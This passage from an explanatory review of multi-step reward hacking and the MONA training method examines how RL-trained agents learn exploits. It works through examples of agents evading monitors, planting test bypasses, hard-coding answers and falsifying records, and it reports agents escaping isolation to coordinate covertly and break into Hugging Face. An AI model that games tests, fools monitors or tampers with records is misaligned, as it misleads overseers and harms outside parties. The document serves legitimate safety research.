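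Developers normally want step-level rewards to meet this condition, but if the outcome reward favours a hack, such rewards leave the hack as the best strategy. Potential-based shaping, a standard way to add intermediate rewards safely, has this effect. It gives each state a number called its potential and rewards the agent for moving to states with higher potential. Suppose the state with thorough tests has a potential of 0.5, while the state with easy tests and the start and end of the episode all have a potential of zero. The agent gains 0.5 when it writes thorough tests and loses 0.5 when the episode ends, so its total reward does not change and easy tests still lead by 0.395.

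### Penalties from a monitor

Developers may also use a monitor (a program or model that looks for a particular kind of bad behaviour) and penalise the agent when it detects that behaviour. If ordinary RL adds this penalty to the later rewards, the same threshold applies, so the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the penalty must exceed 0.395. With a penalty of 0.5, for example, the monitor would have to catch easy tests more than 79% of the time.

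Wong and colleagues made a similar calculation for their programming task. They simulated a monitor that was right 90% of the time and made its mistakes at random. Against this monitor, a hack earned 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt earned about 1.25, so training should favour honest attempts.

A real monitor does not make its mistakes at random, and an agent can change the form of a hack. Suppose an agent working on the sorting problem sometimes writes ten copies of one sorted list and sometimes writes ten different lists that all happen to be sorted already. Neither set of tests would expose a program that returns its input unchanged, but the monitor catches the copies much more often. With a penalty of 1, the returns might be:

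| Tests the agent writes | Return before the penalty | Chance that the monitor objects | Average return after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.695 | 0% | 0.695 |
| Ten copies of one sorted list | 1.090 | 90% | 0.190 |
| Ten different sorted lists | 1.090 | 10% | 0.990 |

Training now discourages the copies and encourages the varied sorted lists. The monitor raises fewer alarms, as it would if the agent had stopped hacking. This can happen even if the agent has no information about the monitor. If the agent occasionally writes the less obvious version, training will reinforce that version because it keeps more of its reward.

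In *Optimization around Control*, a talk on the lessons of the MONA experiments, Farquhar agrees that training against a monitor is a good way to remove whatever triggers it. But he warns that if the behaviour helps with the later task, the agent may well find another way to do it that evades the monitor. His example is the agents that conveyed nationality through the tone of a loan summary. He doubts that companies could leave the monitor out of training and accept its alarms, because they would struggle to justify releasing an agent they knew was misbehaving.

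When Wong and colleagues used real monitors during training, weak penalties left the hack in place, while penalties that made up a large part of the reward encouraged the model to evade the monitor. When the monitor was another language model, the share of hacks with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the monitor was slightly less accurate on these hacks. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes matched or outperformed real monitors of equal or greater accuracy, because their mistakes had no pattern for the model to exploit.

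The researchers avoided evasion in a medical-advice task by using a more capable monitor, lowering its threshold for objecting and including easier questions. The model then agreed with patients' mistaken diagnoses no more often than a model trained without any reward for agreeing. All the experiments used one model with 4 billion parameters and hacks that fit in a single response. An agent can change the form of a multi-step hack at more points, but the experiments did not test whether this makes evasion easier.

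Discarding the attempts that a monitor flags does not remove the incentive either. In the sorting example, this would remove most attempts with ten copies of one list but leave most attempts with ten different lists, which still earn more reward than attempts with thorough tests.

### Hacks that the agent never tries

Training cannot reinforce a hack that the agent never tries, and long hacks may be very rare. If a hack requires five particular actions and the agent takes each one independently 2% of the time, the full sequence would occur about once in 312 million attempts. Each of the programming runs by Wong and colleagues contained 102,400 attempts. At 2% per action, such a run would include, on average, about 41 examples of a two-step hack and fewer than one of a three-step hack.

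The AI researcher Alex Turner makes a broader version of this objection in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). Some RL methods provably find the policy with the highest return, but the proofs assume that the agent explores enough. Value iteration, for example, calculates the value of each state by passing rewards back from the states that follow it, so it would eventually send the agent to the other side of the world for a very rewarding drug if there were one there. Turner argues that real agents do not learn this way. An agent that tried every possible action would soon destroy itself, so developers will not train one to explore so widely.

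The formula for the ordinary RL policy describes the best policy, which training may never find. This limits what the formula can predict. It also limits what one can conclude from the grid world with the camera, because Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration for their main results there. Value iteration considers every action, so the agent did not have to discover by chance that it could block the camera. They also trained a neural network by trial and error, and it found the hack too, but the grid was only a few squares wide.

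An agent can learn a long hack gradually if parts of it raise the reward on their own. Suppose the agent leaves a few difficult cases out of its tests and the average score of its programs rises from 0.60 to 0.65. Training reinforces the slightly easier tests, and the agent's next attempts vary around this new habit, so some of the tests will be easier still. The agent can reach ten identical tests through a series of small changes that each raise the reward.

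Transcripts from the programming task suggest this kind of progression. After 300 to 400 updates, the agent trained with ordinary RL wrote competent programs but already tended to write narrow tests. For one problem, it had to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a string. Nearly all its tests used a single word, so they could not reveal a program that failed on a whole sentence. After about 500 updates, the agent typically wrote ten identical tests. Later, it settled on programs that returned the same value for every input. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the narrow tests may have been the first sign of the hack, before it was clearly visible in the scores.

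Some hacks give no reward for partial progress. In the grid world, blocking the camera earns a reward only once the second box is in the hole. If the grid were much larger and the agent moved at random, it might never complete the sequence.

Language models, however, have been trained on text about software tests, graders and ways to cheat them, so a model may generate the whole plan at the start instead of reaching it through random movement. Its later actions then depend on that plan and are far from independent. If a model generates a five-action plan and takes the first action in 2% of attempts, and then has a 90% chance of completing each of the other four, the full hack occurs in about 1.3% of attempts, or once in 76, compared with once in 312 million when the actions were independent.

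Turner accepts part of this point in a later essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. He had not realised in 2022 that language models would begin RL already familiar with ideas such as reward, and that training could then reinforce those ideas. The model that Wong and colleagues trained replaced the test function even though no prompt or example suggested doing so. That hack took only one response, so it does not show how often a model would come up with one that takes several.

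An agent may fail to learn a strategy even after trying it and being rewarded for it. Farquhar and colleagues built another task, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. Each agent had a limit price for every auction, and its reward for winning was the difference between that limit and the price it paid. Over an episode, each agent had the higher limit in half the auctions. The researchers expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns, with the agent that had the higher limit winning the item for as little as a penny.

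The agents tried to coordinate. Some told each other their limits, and others hid a signal in their bids, opening at 0.0001 if their limit was higher than usual and at 0.01 if it was lower. Their rewards jumped when they coordinated, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did when training treated each auction separately. The researchers think the likely cause was the difficulty of training two agents at once over much longer episodes. Coordination may also be less stable between two agents than within a single agent that writes easy tests for itself, because either bidder can win an auction by outbidding a partner that is holding back.

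The four conditions therefore predict which way training will push an agent, but not how often the agent will learn the hack. That depends on how often it tries the preparatory step, how much it gains from doing so, and how much noise hides the gain.

### Whether the agent has to want reward

Turner's main claim in *Reward is not the optimization target* is that trained agents will usually not want reward. On this view, an agent that takes a preparatory step is usually not doing so *in order to* get a reward later. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward.

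Turner imagines people training an agent to put rubbish in a bin by pressing a button to reward it each time it succeeds. The agent earns these rewards by recognising rubbish and moving it, so training strengthens its tendency to do those things. The agent may later discover that the button controls its training. But training has never strengthened a desire for the button to be pressed, so Turner sees no reason for the agent to seize the button.

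Even if Turner is right, agents can learn multi-step reward hacks. In the worked example, the agent writes more easy tests because attempts that contained them earned more than the average. It does not have to want a return of 1.090 or even know that rewards exist. The argument requires only that reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it, which is how Turner himself describes reward.

In the later essay, Turner distinguishes reward optimization from specification gaming, in which an agent finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as hard-coding the answers to tests. He considers almost all the reward hacking seen in language models to be specification gaming. Writing easy tests also fits that description.

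Others disagree with Turner about what agents will want. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on the forum LessWrong, notes that the writer Gwern considers reward the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. Turner still predicts that RL alone will not produce a reward optimizer, but he now thinks such an agent is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is.

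The dispute matters for hacks the agent has never tried. An agent with a habit of writing easy tests will write them in situations like those in its training, but an agent that wants reward could work out a new hack and carry it out on the first attempt, without first finding it by chance.

Training on easy tests could leave an agent with any of several goals. It might favour short, repetitive tests, or it might try to pass whatever tests it faces. Either goal would produce the same behaviour in training, so the returns in the worked example are equally compatible with both. If a developer then supplied a thorough set of tests, an agent with the first goal might write an honest program, while an agent with the second might look for a way to cheat.

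*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a forum essay, argues that nobody can tell from a model's behaviour alone whether it learned to exploit a faulty reward, because this depends on the reward it had in training. The essay speculates that developers could make a model cheat more on tasks just by training it to be eager to satisfy users, in conversations with no opportunity to cheat. To show that delayed reward caused an agent to learn a hack, researchers would need training records, including how often the agent took the preparatory step and what return followed.

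## Evidence from agents on long coding and security tasks

Developers rarely publish such training records. Most studies of current agents give a finished model a long task and examine what it does. These studies can show that agents carry out multi-step exploits and, if carefully designed, that longer tasks lead to more of them. They provide much weaker evidence that training on outcomes taught the agents to exploit.

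### Exploits in large software projects

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 20 software tasks that the researchers estimate would take an expert 40 to 400 hours each. One task was to rewrite Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many computers, in a different programming language. The researchers ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, for 1,300 attempts in total. Agents had two to ten hours per task, and no combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

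The researchers used a language-model judge to help review the record of every attempt. In 13.8% of attempts, the agent took at least one action that looked like part of an exploit, such as probing the grader. In 132 attempts (10.2%), it submitted work containing a deliberate bypass of the tests. Agents tried an exploit on 15 of the 20 tasks and submitted one on 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 submitted a bypass in 26% of its attempts, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 0.5%.

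None of the 132 submissions earned any reward, because the benchmark's defences caught them all. Strictly, none was a multi-step reward hack, since the definition requires a high return. Had these been training episodes, training would not have reinforced the bypasses. However, an exploit that fooled both the defences and the reviewers would appear in the data as an honest success. Desai and colleagues therefore treat their rates of attempted exploits as lower bounds, and the count of zero successful exploits may also be too low.

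Several attempts took 30 to 40 steps or more. In one, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked on the Kubernetes task for about 25 steps and decided that an honest solution was infeasible. The grader would restore the original test files before running them, so the agent planted code that would run after the restoration. This code emptied the real tests and added 3,005 dummy ones, just above the 3,000 passing tests that the task required. The plan had the structure of a multi-step hack because it relied on what the agent had worked out about the order of grading. But the exploit needed fewer steps than the record shows, because an agent that already understood the grader could have planted the code in one action.

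In another attempt, Gemini 3.5 Flash did substantial honest work on an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. It then had to make the interpreter reject invalid inputs. At about step 1,500, it decided to detect when a test expected a rejection instead of checking whether the input was valid. The attempt would pass only if every test succeeded, so both the honest work and the false check were necessary. If the exploit had worked, it would have met the definition, even though the early steps were honest.

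Exploit attempts used between 5% and 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. An agent with limited time can therefore try an exploit when it could not finish the real work. But most honest attempts also failed, so these figures do not show how many tokens each method needs to succeed. An agent that gives up on the real work early also uses fewer tokens, whether or not it then tries an exploit.

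*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reports an exploit that did score well. Agents wrote 30 kinds of program, ranging from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000 lines). The agents could run a set of visible tests as often as they liked while they worked. The researchers then ran hidden tests to check whether each program met its written specification.

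One task was to build a compiler, which translates a program into instructions that a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" looked up each program in the table and returned the stored output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

The agent collected the outputs and then looked them up, which raised the score to 97%, compared with 53% for a genuine compiler it had written earlier in the same run. If the visible score is the reward, this is a multi-step reward hack, and so is hard-coding when an agent must first open the test file. The agent worked inside a search program that selected versions by their visible scores, so the program selected the lookup table over the compiler. Zhao and colleagues did not train any models, so the case shows that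 selection by outcome can favour an exploit within one task, but does not show a model learning to exploit.

*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects further cases. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. This is a clear preparatory step, because such a submission helps only by revealing what a later one has to pass. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then tried to find the answers online and decode them. It succeeded twice and failed 16 times.

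Some of the larger numbers in the review cover more than multi-step hacking. The software company Cursor used a model to audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at real programming problems. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known fix instead of deriving one. An agent might retrieve a fix with a single search, so the 63% figure does not measure multi-step hacking specifically. The review also relies partly on *SpecBench*, so its agreement with that study is not independent evidence.

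These cases leave little doubt that agents carry out multi-step exploits and that some of these exploits earn high scores. It is much less clear how often this happens, because none of the studies separately counts successful exploits that needed at least two steps.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal security evaluation gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident primarily to an internal research model that was running with reduced safeguards and was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. The model was a prototype the company did not intend to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

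METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest independent account of the agents' reasoning. The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives software with a known weakness and must retrieve a secret string, called a flag, to prove that it exploited that weakness. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness did not allow the required attack. Agents with impossible tasks were usually the ones that started the search for ways to cheat.

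OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but the agents found a way to exchange messages through software they shared. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. But based on a paper about ExploitGym, they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. To make a false solution look genuine and hide the evidence that they had already seen the flag, they tried to replace the software under attack, alter their own records and tamper with the grading. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this work. METR concludes that the agents seemed to want information about how the scorer worked more than a set of answers.

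The parts of the plan depended on one another. The agents believed that a flag was useless without a convincing record of how they had obtained it, and that they could not fake that record without knowing what the scorer checked. The agents also depended on each other's work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone.

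The attack nevertheless fits the definition of a multi-step reward hack poorly. As METR understands it, OpenAI had not implemented the transcript check, so an agent could have passed by submitting the generated flag. If so, the agents did not need to break into Hugging Face to get a high score, and their multi-step plan was based on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue a long and harmful plan to get a later score, but not that the plan would have earned more than a simpler cheat.

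Some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. This is surprising if training reinforces each agent only for its own return. METR's partial explanation is that some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen the flag.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts to examine. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, an agent had successfully falsified part of the record of its commands, though only on a small scale in the cases they saw. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing removed was important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

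### Whether longer tasks lead to more hacking

Zhao and colleagues measured what they call the reward hacking gap. If a program passes a share *v* of the visible tests and a share *h* of the hidden ones, the gap is

$$\Delta = v - h$$

Each visible test covers one feature, while the hidden tests combine features. For a database, one visible test might check that it can join two tables and another that it can group results, while a hidden test does both in one query. The written specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets of tests.

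The gap was larger for larger programs. On tasks whose reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines, the worst gap was 21 percentage points. On tasks with more than 25,000 lines, it reached 100 points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program size.

Size predicted the gap only loosely, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Some of the largest tasks also had few hidden tests. One 30,000-line database task had only 11, so each failed test added about nine points to the gap. The 100-point figure is a worst case and is weak evidence about a typical large program.

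Zhao and colleagues write that any positive gap reflects an agent gaming the tests, but their own examples suggest otherwise:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Hidden tests passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Genuine compiler from the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with features built separately | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
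| Compiler built under human supervision | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

Only the lookup table was a prepared exploit. In the database, each feature worked by itself, but the grouping code could not find columns from a joined table. Zhao and colleagues say this agent was not deliberately hacking. Its work was not a multi-step hack either, because each feature passed its visible tests without help from the others.

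Claude Opus 4.6 built the supervised compiler in a separate project, under continuous human supervision and with a different set of tests, which contained only valid programs. The compiler passed more than 97% of the hidden tests that combined features in valid programs, but it often accepted invalid ones. Its gap came mainly from this failure, which the tests used to build it didn't cover.

Even if an agent doesn't try to exploit the tests, ordinary mistakes can produce a large gap between visible and hidden test scores that grows with program size. Suppose a program passes every visible test, but each interaction between two features works only 95% of the time. A hidden test that relies on one interaction will pass 95% of the time, while one that relies on ten will pass about 60%, so the gap grows from 5 to 40 points.

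Comparing models of different capability also suggests that the gap between visible and hidden test results comes mainly from ordinary failure. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but those with lower scores on a general knowledge benchmark passed fewer hidden tests. Hacking could also explain this pattern, because a weaker agent has more to gain from an exploit. However, when the researchers inspected the programs, they found that deliberate exploits were rare and that weaker models more often built features that did not work together. The gap therefore shows that visible tests overstate quality, but it is a poor measure of multi-step hacking.

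Giving agents more time did not reliably close the gap. In an earlier study that Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics chips. After 10 steps, 26.4% of tasks had a faster small program but no speedup in the full system. After 100 steps, the share was 57.8%. These figures also mix exploits with ordinary failures, because speeding up one component may make little difference to a large system.

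Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, looked for exploits directly, using records of what agents read, ran and changed. The benchmark has four families of tasks, such as processing data or searching logs, and includes shortcuts that agents do not need to complete them. Thaman tested 13 models, all since superseded, on separate tasks and on chains of up to seven tasks, where later tasks depended on the results of earlier ones.

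Some of the exploits clearly depended on several steps. One task required a trained model and a report on its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, read the program that checked submissions and inferred that it would not open the model file. It then invented plausible accuracy figures and submitted them with an empty model file. The checker required both files, so neither would have passed alone. Thaman detected the exploit by recomputing the results on hidden data. The benchmark counts an exploit whether or not it earned a good final score, so its rates measure how often agents attempt exploits.

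Exploits were rare in chains of one or two tasks, became somewhat more common up to four, rose sharply at five, and did not increase further at six or seven. The fifth task in each family was also the first that the grader checked against information the agent could not see. Thaman suggests that agents took more shortcuts once they could no longer check their own work, so length itself may not explain the jump. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so a single exploit changes a model's rate at that length by 20 percentage points.

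A different comparison held the available shortcuts fixed while making the honest work harder. The median successful honest solution took 12 tool calls on the standard tasks and 23 on the hard ones. No model had a lower exploit rate on the hard tasks:

| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| OpenAI o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
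| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The agents had no more shortcuts available on the hard tasks than on the easier ones, but they used them more often, presumably because solving the hard tasks without them took more effort. The hard tasks also had tighter time limits and trickier inputs, so length was not the only difference.

Agents do not always try to hack the reward on long tasks. Desai and colleagues analysed 526 failed attempts from half of their tasks. One task, which asked agents to match up two biological networks, accounted for 61 of the failures. The agent ran out of time in 29 of those and tried to hack the reward in none. On another task, which asked agents to build a programming tool that behaves like an existing one, 25 of the 61 failures involved hacking. A task's opportunities for hacking may therefore matter more than its length.

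The evidence moderately supports the claim that longer tasks leave more room for exploits. A long task usually has more files, checks and intermediate results that an agent could misuse. But long tasks are usually also harder, and none of these studies varies length while keeping difficulty and the ways to cheat the same.

### Whether outcome training caused the behaviour

The main evidence that training affects exploit rates comes from Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training on text, but DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero with RL. V3 used an exploit 0.6% of the time (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%), compared with 13.9% for R1-Zero (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

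This is good evidence that the two models behave differently. But the intervals only describe uncertainty about these particular models, not how much the rate would vary if DeepSeek repeated the training. Measuring that would require several models trained in each way. Thaman describes the comparison as observational because the whole later stage of training differed, not just the use of RL.

The comparison also lacks the original model from before that stage. If that model exploited tasks 14% of the time, the examples might have taught V3 to stop while RL changed little. If it exploited them 0.6% of the time, the increase must have come from R1-Zero's later training. Even then, delayed reward across several actions need not be the cause. A model trained only on problems it answered in one response could have learned to look for shortcuts there and then done the same on longer tasks.

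Thaman finds the same pattern at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, where models that relied more heavily on RL for reasoning had higher exploit rates. But these models also differ in age, ability and other training. Thaman counts RL as part of the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, yet neither had a recorded exploit on the standard tasks, so RL alone does not determine how often a model exploits a task.

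Training cannot explain every difference in exploit rates either. Among the failed attempts that Desai and colleagues analysed, GPT-5.5 hacked the reward in 57% when it ran in one agent program and 24% when it ran in another, with no change to its training. The figures cover only failed attempts, but they show how much an exploit rate can depend on the software around the model.

Some studies in Rogero's review follow a model during training. In one, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research trained o3 and tested what it did when a person's instructions conflicted with the grader's preferences. The model increasingly favoured the grader as training progressed. This is closer to causal evidence than a comparison of finished models, but it does not separate the effect of rewarding one action from that of crediting earlier actions with a later reward.

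Rogero also argues that training reinforced the cooperation between OpenAI's agents before the July break-in. For more than two months, models in training had misused an internal system, at first to exchange messages. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in early July, closed the weaknesses and continued training. OpenAI also dates the behaviour to more than two months before the incident, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news report on the company's findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs in that time.

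This history makes it plausible that training contributed, but it does not show that the messages increased the agents' reward. METR's investigation did not cover the earlier training incidents. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to examine whether they can trace misbehaviour to particular RL runs. To find this out for July, investigators would have to compare returns from training episodes in which agents used the messages with returns from otherwise similar episodes in which they did not.

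Training other than outcome-based RL can also produce exploit-like shortcuts. Rogero describes models trained on labelled chest scans to recognise pneumonia. They learned to identify hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

To isolate the effect of delayed reward, researchers could give many copies of one model the same long coding tasks. Each task would contain a known hack that requires a preparatory step early on and an exploit much later. The researchers would first measure how often the copies took the preparatory step before further training. They would then train several copies with ordinary RL and several with the same rewards but an optimization horizon too short to connect the two steps. They would train a third group with ordinary RL but close the loophole used by the later exploit.

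Delayed reward would be the likely cause if the preparatory step became more common only under ordinary RL with the loophole open. If the step became equally common in every group, the cause would be something else, perhaps the model's earlier training or the step-level rewards. Training several copies of the model for each group would show whether the difference between groups was larger than the normal variation between runs. Farquhar and colleagues made comparisons of this kind, but on much smaller tasks.

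## How myopic optimization with non-myopic approval works

Ordinary RL can reinforce preparation for a hack because it credits early steps with later reward. Myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, removes that credit by training each action only on its own immediate reward. Part of this reward comes from an overseer, who forecasts how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to prepare for later steps, but training encourages only preparation that looks useful to the overseer.

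### Myopic optimization alone

Ordinary RL looks for the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. Myopic optimization drops the later reward:

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a\, r(s_i, a)$$

Myopic optimization is the same as setting the discount factor γ to 0, or the optimization horizon to 1. The agent still carries out the whole task, and its early actions still affect what happens later. In the small programming task, easy tests still raise the program's score, but that score no longer makes the model more likely to write easy tests.

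Myopic optimization also removes the credit for useful preparation. If the agent in the grid world with the camera is three squares from a box, every available move gets a reward of −0.01. An agent trained only on immediate reward therefore has no reason to walk towards the box instead of away from it. Training would reinforce the final push into the hole but not the moves that made it possible.

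Myopic training can still produce far-sighted behaviour. Language models learn to predict one token at a time, yet they write coherent paragraphs because the people who wrote their training text planned ahead. An agent built on such a model may read the documentation before writing a program because it imitates people who do. Farquhar and colleagues note that this imitation is sometimes good enough. When it isn't, training on immediate reward alone cannot improve the agent's preparation.

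### Adding the overseer's forecast

MONA supplies the missing foresight through a second reward. If *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's approval, the objective is

$$\pi(s_i) = \arg\max_a \big(r^I(s_i,a) + r^A(s_i,a)\big)$$

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how much an action will help with the rest of the task. In the grid world, an overseer might give 0.2 points for a move towards a box and nothing for a move away from it. The agent then has a reason to approach the box, even though training optimizes each action only for its immediate reward.

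In ordinary RL, the value of an early action depends on the rewards that follow it, whereas in MONA it depends on a forecast that the overseer makes without observing the consequences. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that an entire research project could go into judging an action, since training does not have to happen while the agent is working. The overseer could also ask the agent to explain its plan, although this lets the agent argue persuasively for a bad one. How much protection approval gives depends on how it is constructed.

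This can work even if the overseer does not recognise a hack. Suppose the overseer sees the agent push a box in front of the camera but does not know that this would let a second box earn a point. The move does not seem to help get a box into the hole, so the overseer gives no approval, and the agent loses 0.01 points.

Approval resembles potential-based shaping, in which the agent gained a bonus for thorough tests and then lost the same amount at the end of the episode. Under MONA, that later loss would not count against the tests, so the bonus would keep its full effect.

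The two parts of the reward can be hard to tell apart in practice. In the programming task, the grade for the tests works as approval, because good tests matter only for the program they lead to. Farquhar and colleagues gave each step a single reward without splitting it into parts.

### One training update

Suppose the model writes thorough tests and then a program that passes 60% of them. An update goes as follows:

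1. The model reads the problem and writes its tests. The training software keeps the first ten.
2. The grader scores the tests at 0.95, which gives a reward of 0.095 after weighting.
3. The model reads the problem and the tests, then writes a program. The software runs the program and gives it a reward of 0.60.
4. The software cuts the attempt into two one-step episodes. One contains the problem, the tests and the reward of 0.095. The other contains the problem with the tests, the program and the reward of 0.60.
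5. A standard policy-gradient method updates the model's weights as if the two episodes had come from separate tasks.

In symbols, the change in the weights is proportional to

$$\sum_i \big(r^I_i + r^A_i - b_i\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

where *b* is now the typical reward at that step. The action's own reward has replaced the return, which for the tests would have been 0.695. Developers can keep their existing training method because only the data they feed into it changes.

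Both methods treat the program the same way because it is the last step and no reward follows it. Under MONA, the agent can still learn to write better programs by trying to pass its tests.

The same weights still produce both steps, so an update that changes how the model writes programs may also change how it writes tests, even though the tests received no credit for the program. The argument about incentives does not cover such side effects.

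### The test-writing example under MONA

In the earlier example, easy tests had a return of 1.090 under ordinary RL and thorough tests had a return of 0.695. MONA counts only the reward for the tests themselves, which is 0.090 for easy tests and 0.095 for thorough ones, so thorough tests now score 0.005 higher. If the agent writes easy tests in 2% of its attempts, its average reward for tests is 0.0949. Easy tests score 0.0049 below that average, so training makes them less common.

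Under MONA, the gain from the hack no longer matters. With ordinary RL, when the agent reused its tests for twenty programs, it took a penalty of almost 8 on easy tests to remove the incentive to write them. With MONA, thorough tests come out 0.005 ahead of easy ones whether the agent uses them once or twenty times.

However, this is a small difference, and a noisy grader could hide it for a while. On the grader's own scale from 0 to 1, the two kinds of test are 0.05 apart. If individual grades vary at random with a standard deviation of 0.2, training would need about 130 examples of each kind before the gap stood out clearly from chance. Random noise slows learning without favouring either kind of test, but a consistent preference in the grader would steer it:

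| Rater's preference | Reward for thorough tests | Reward for easy tests | MONA favours | Ordinary RL favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.095 | 0.090 | Thorough, by 0.005 | Easy, by 0.395 |
| None | 0.095 | 0.095 | Neither | Easy, by 0.400 |
| Easy tests | 0.090 | 0.095 | Easy, by 0.005 | Easy, by 0.405 |

The rater's opinion hardly affects ordinary RL in this example, but it decides the result under MONA.

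### Filan's objection

Filan asked Lindner why MONA would avoid easy tests. Easy tests can be correct, so a grader that checks only correctness should reward them as much as thorough ones. This is the tie in the table, where training favors neither kind of test on average, so the model's choice depends on its starting tendencies.

Lindner replied that a model would probably not start out writing trivial tests, and that nothing in MONA would push it towards them. Filan was less sure, because trivial tests are the shortest and simplest ones to write.

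Lindner thinks the agents in the experiment avoided easy tests mainly because the grader slightly favoured more comprehensive ones, even though the researchers had told it to check correctness. He considers this a reasonable model of a person who cannot fully evaluate the tests but finds it odd to see the same one every time. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, so his explanation is untested.

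The written grading instructions make Filan's objection stronger. A test gets 1 point if its input is valid and its answer is correct, and 0.3 points if only one of these is true. The grade for the set is the average. If the grader followed these instructions exactly, ten copies of one correct test would get a full score of 1, while a varied set with one wrong answer would get 0.93. After weighting, the easy tests would score 0.100 and the varied set 0.093, so MONA would reinforce the easy tests.

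Varied tests include harder cases, so an agent writing them can realistically make mistakes. In one transcript, an agent trained with MONA wrote varied tests for the problem of capitalising the first and last letters of each word, and gave a wrong answer for a whole sentence. Such mistakes could push agents towards easier tests, but the MONA agents did not learn to write trivial ones. The grader may have gone beyond its instructions, as Lindner thinks, or any push towards easy tests may have been too weak to show.

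The disagreement extends beyond this task. Filan pointed out that if overseers reward preparation for a hack as much as normal work, the result depends heavily on what the model tries first. Lindner does not expect such ties to be common, because he thinks preparatory steps will usually look strange and an overseer only has to reward them slightly less than a useful action. A very capable agent might make the preparation look good, but he expects the versions it would find by default to look worse than an honest plan.

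This is convincing for the camera, because blocking it serves no honest purpose, but less convincing when honest agents take the same preparatory step. A coding agent might open a test file to understand the requirements or to hard-code the answers, and a sensible overseer would approve of opening it in either case. If the hard-coded program then scores well, MONA reinforces both steps, each for its own reward, even though together they form a multi-step reward hack. MONA removes the extra credit that preparation gets from a later exploit, but it does not prevent a hack in which every step earns a good reward on its own.

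Outcome feedback might correct a rater's mistaken preference for easy tests if developers had a better measure of the outcome. For example, they could score each program on thorough tests that the agent had not written. Writing easy tests would then no longer raise the agent's score, and writing thorough ones might help it produce a better program. Ordinary RL could therefore favour thorough tests despite the rater's preference, but MONA would still follow that preference.

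### What the incentive theorem proves

Farquhar and colleagues express the difference between the two methods as a theorem about causal influence diagrams. These diagrams show an agent's decision, its consequences and the rewards that count towards it, with arrows from each item to the items it directly affects. The agent has a control incentive on an item if it could get more of the counted reward by controlling that item directly. For example, an agent trained with ordinary RL has a control incentive on the program's score when it writes the tests.

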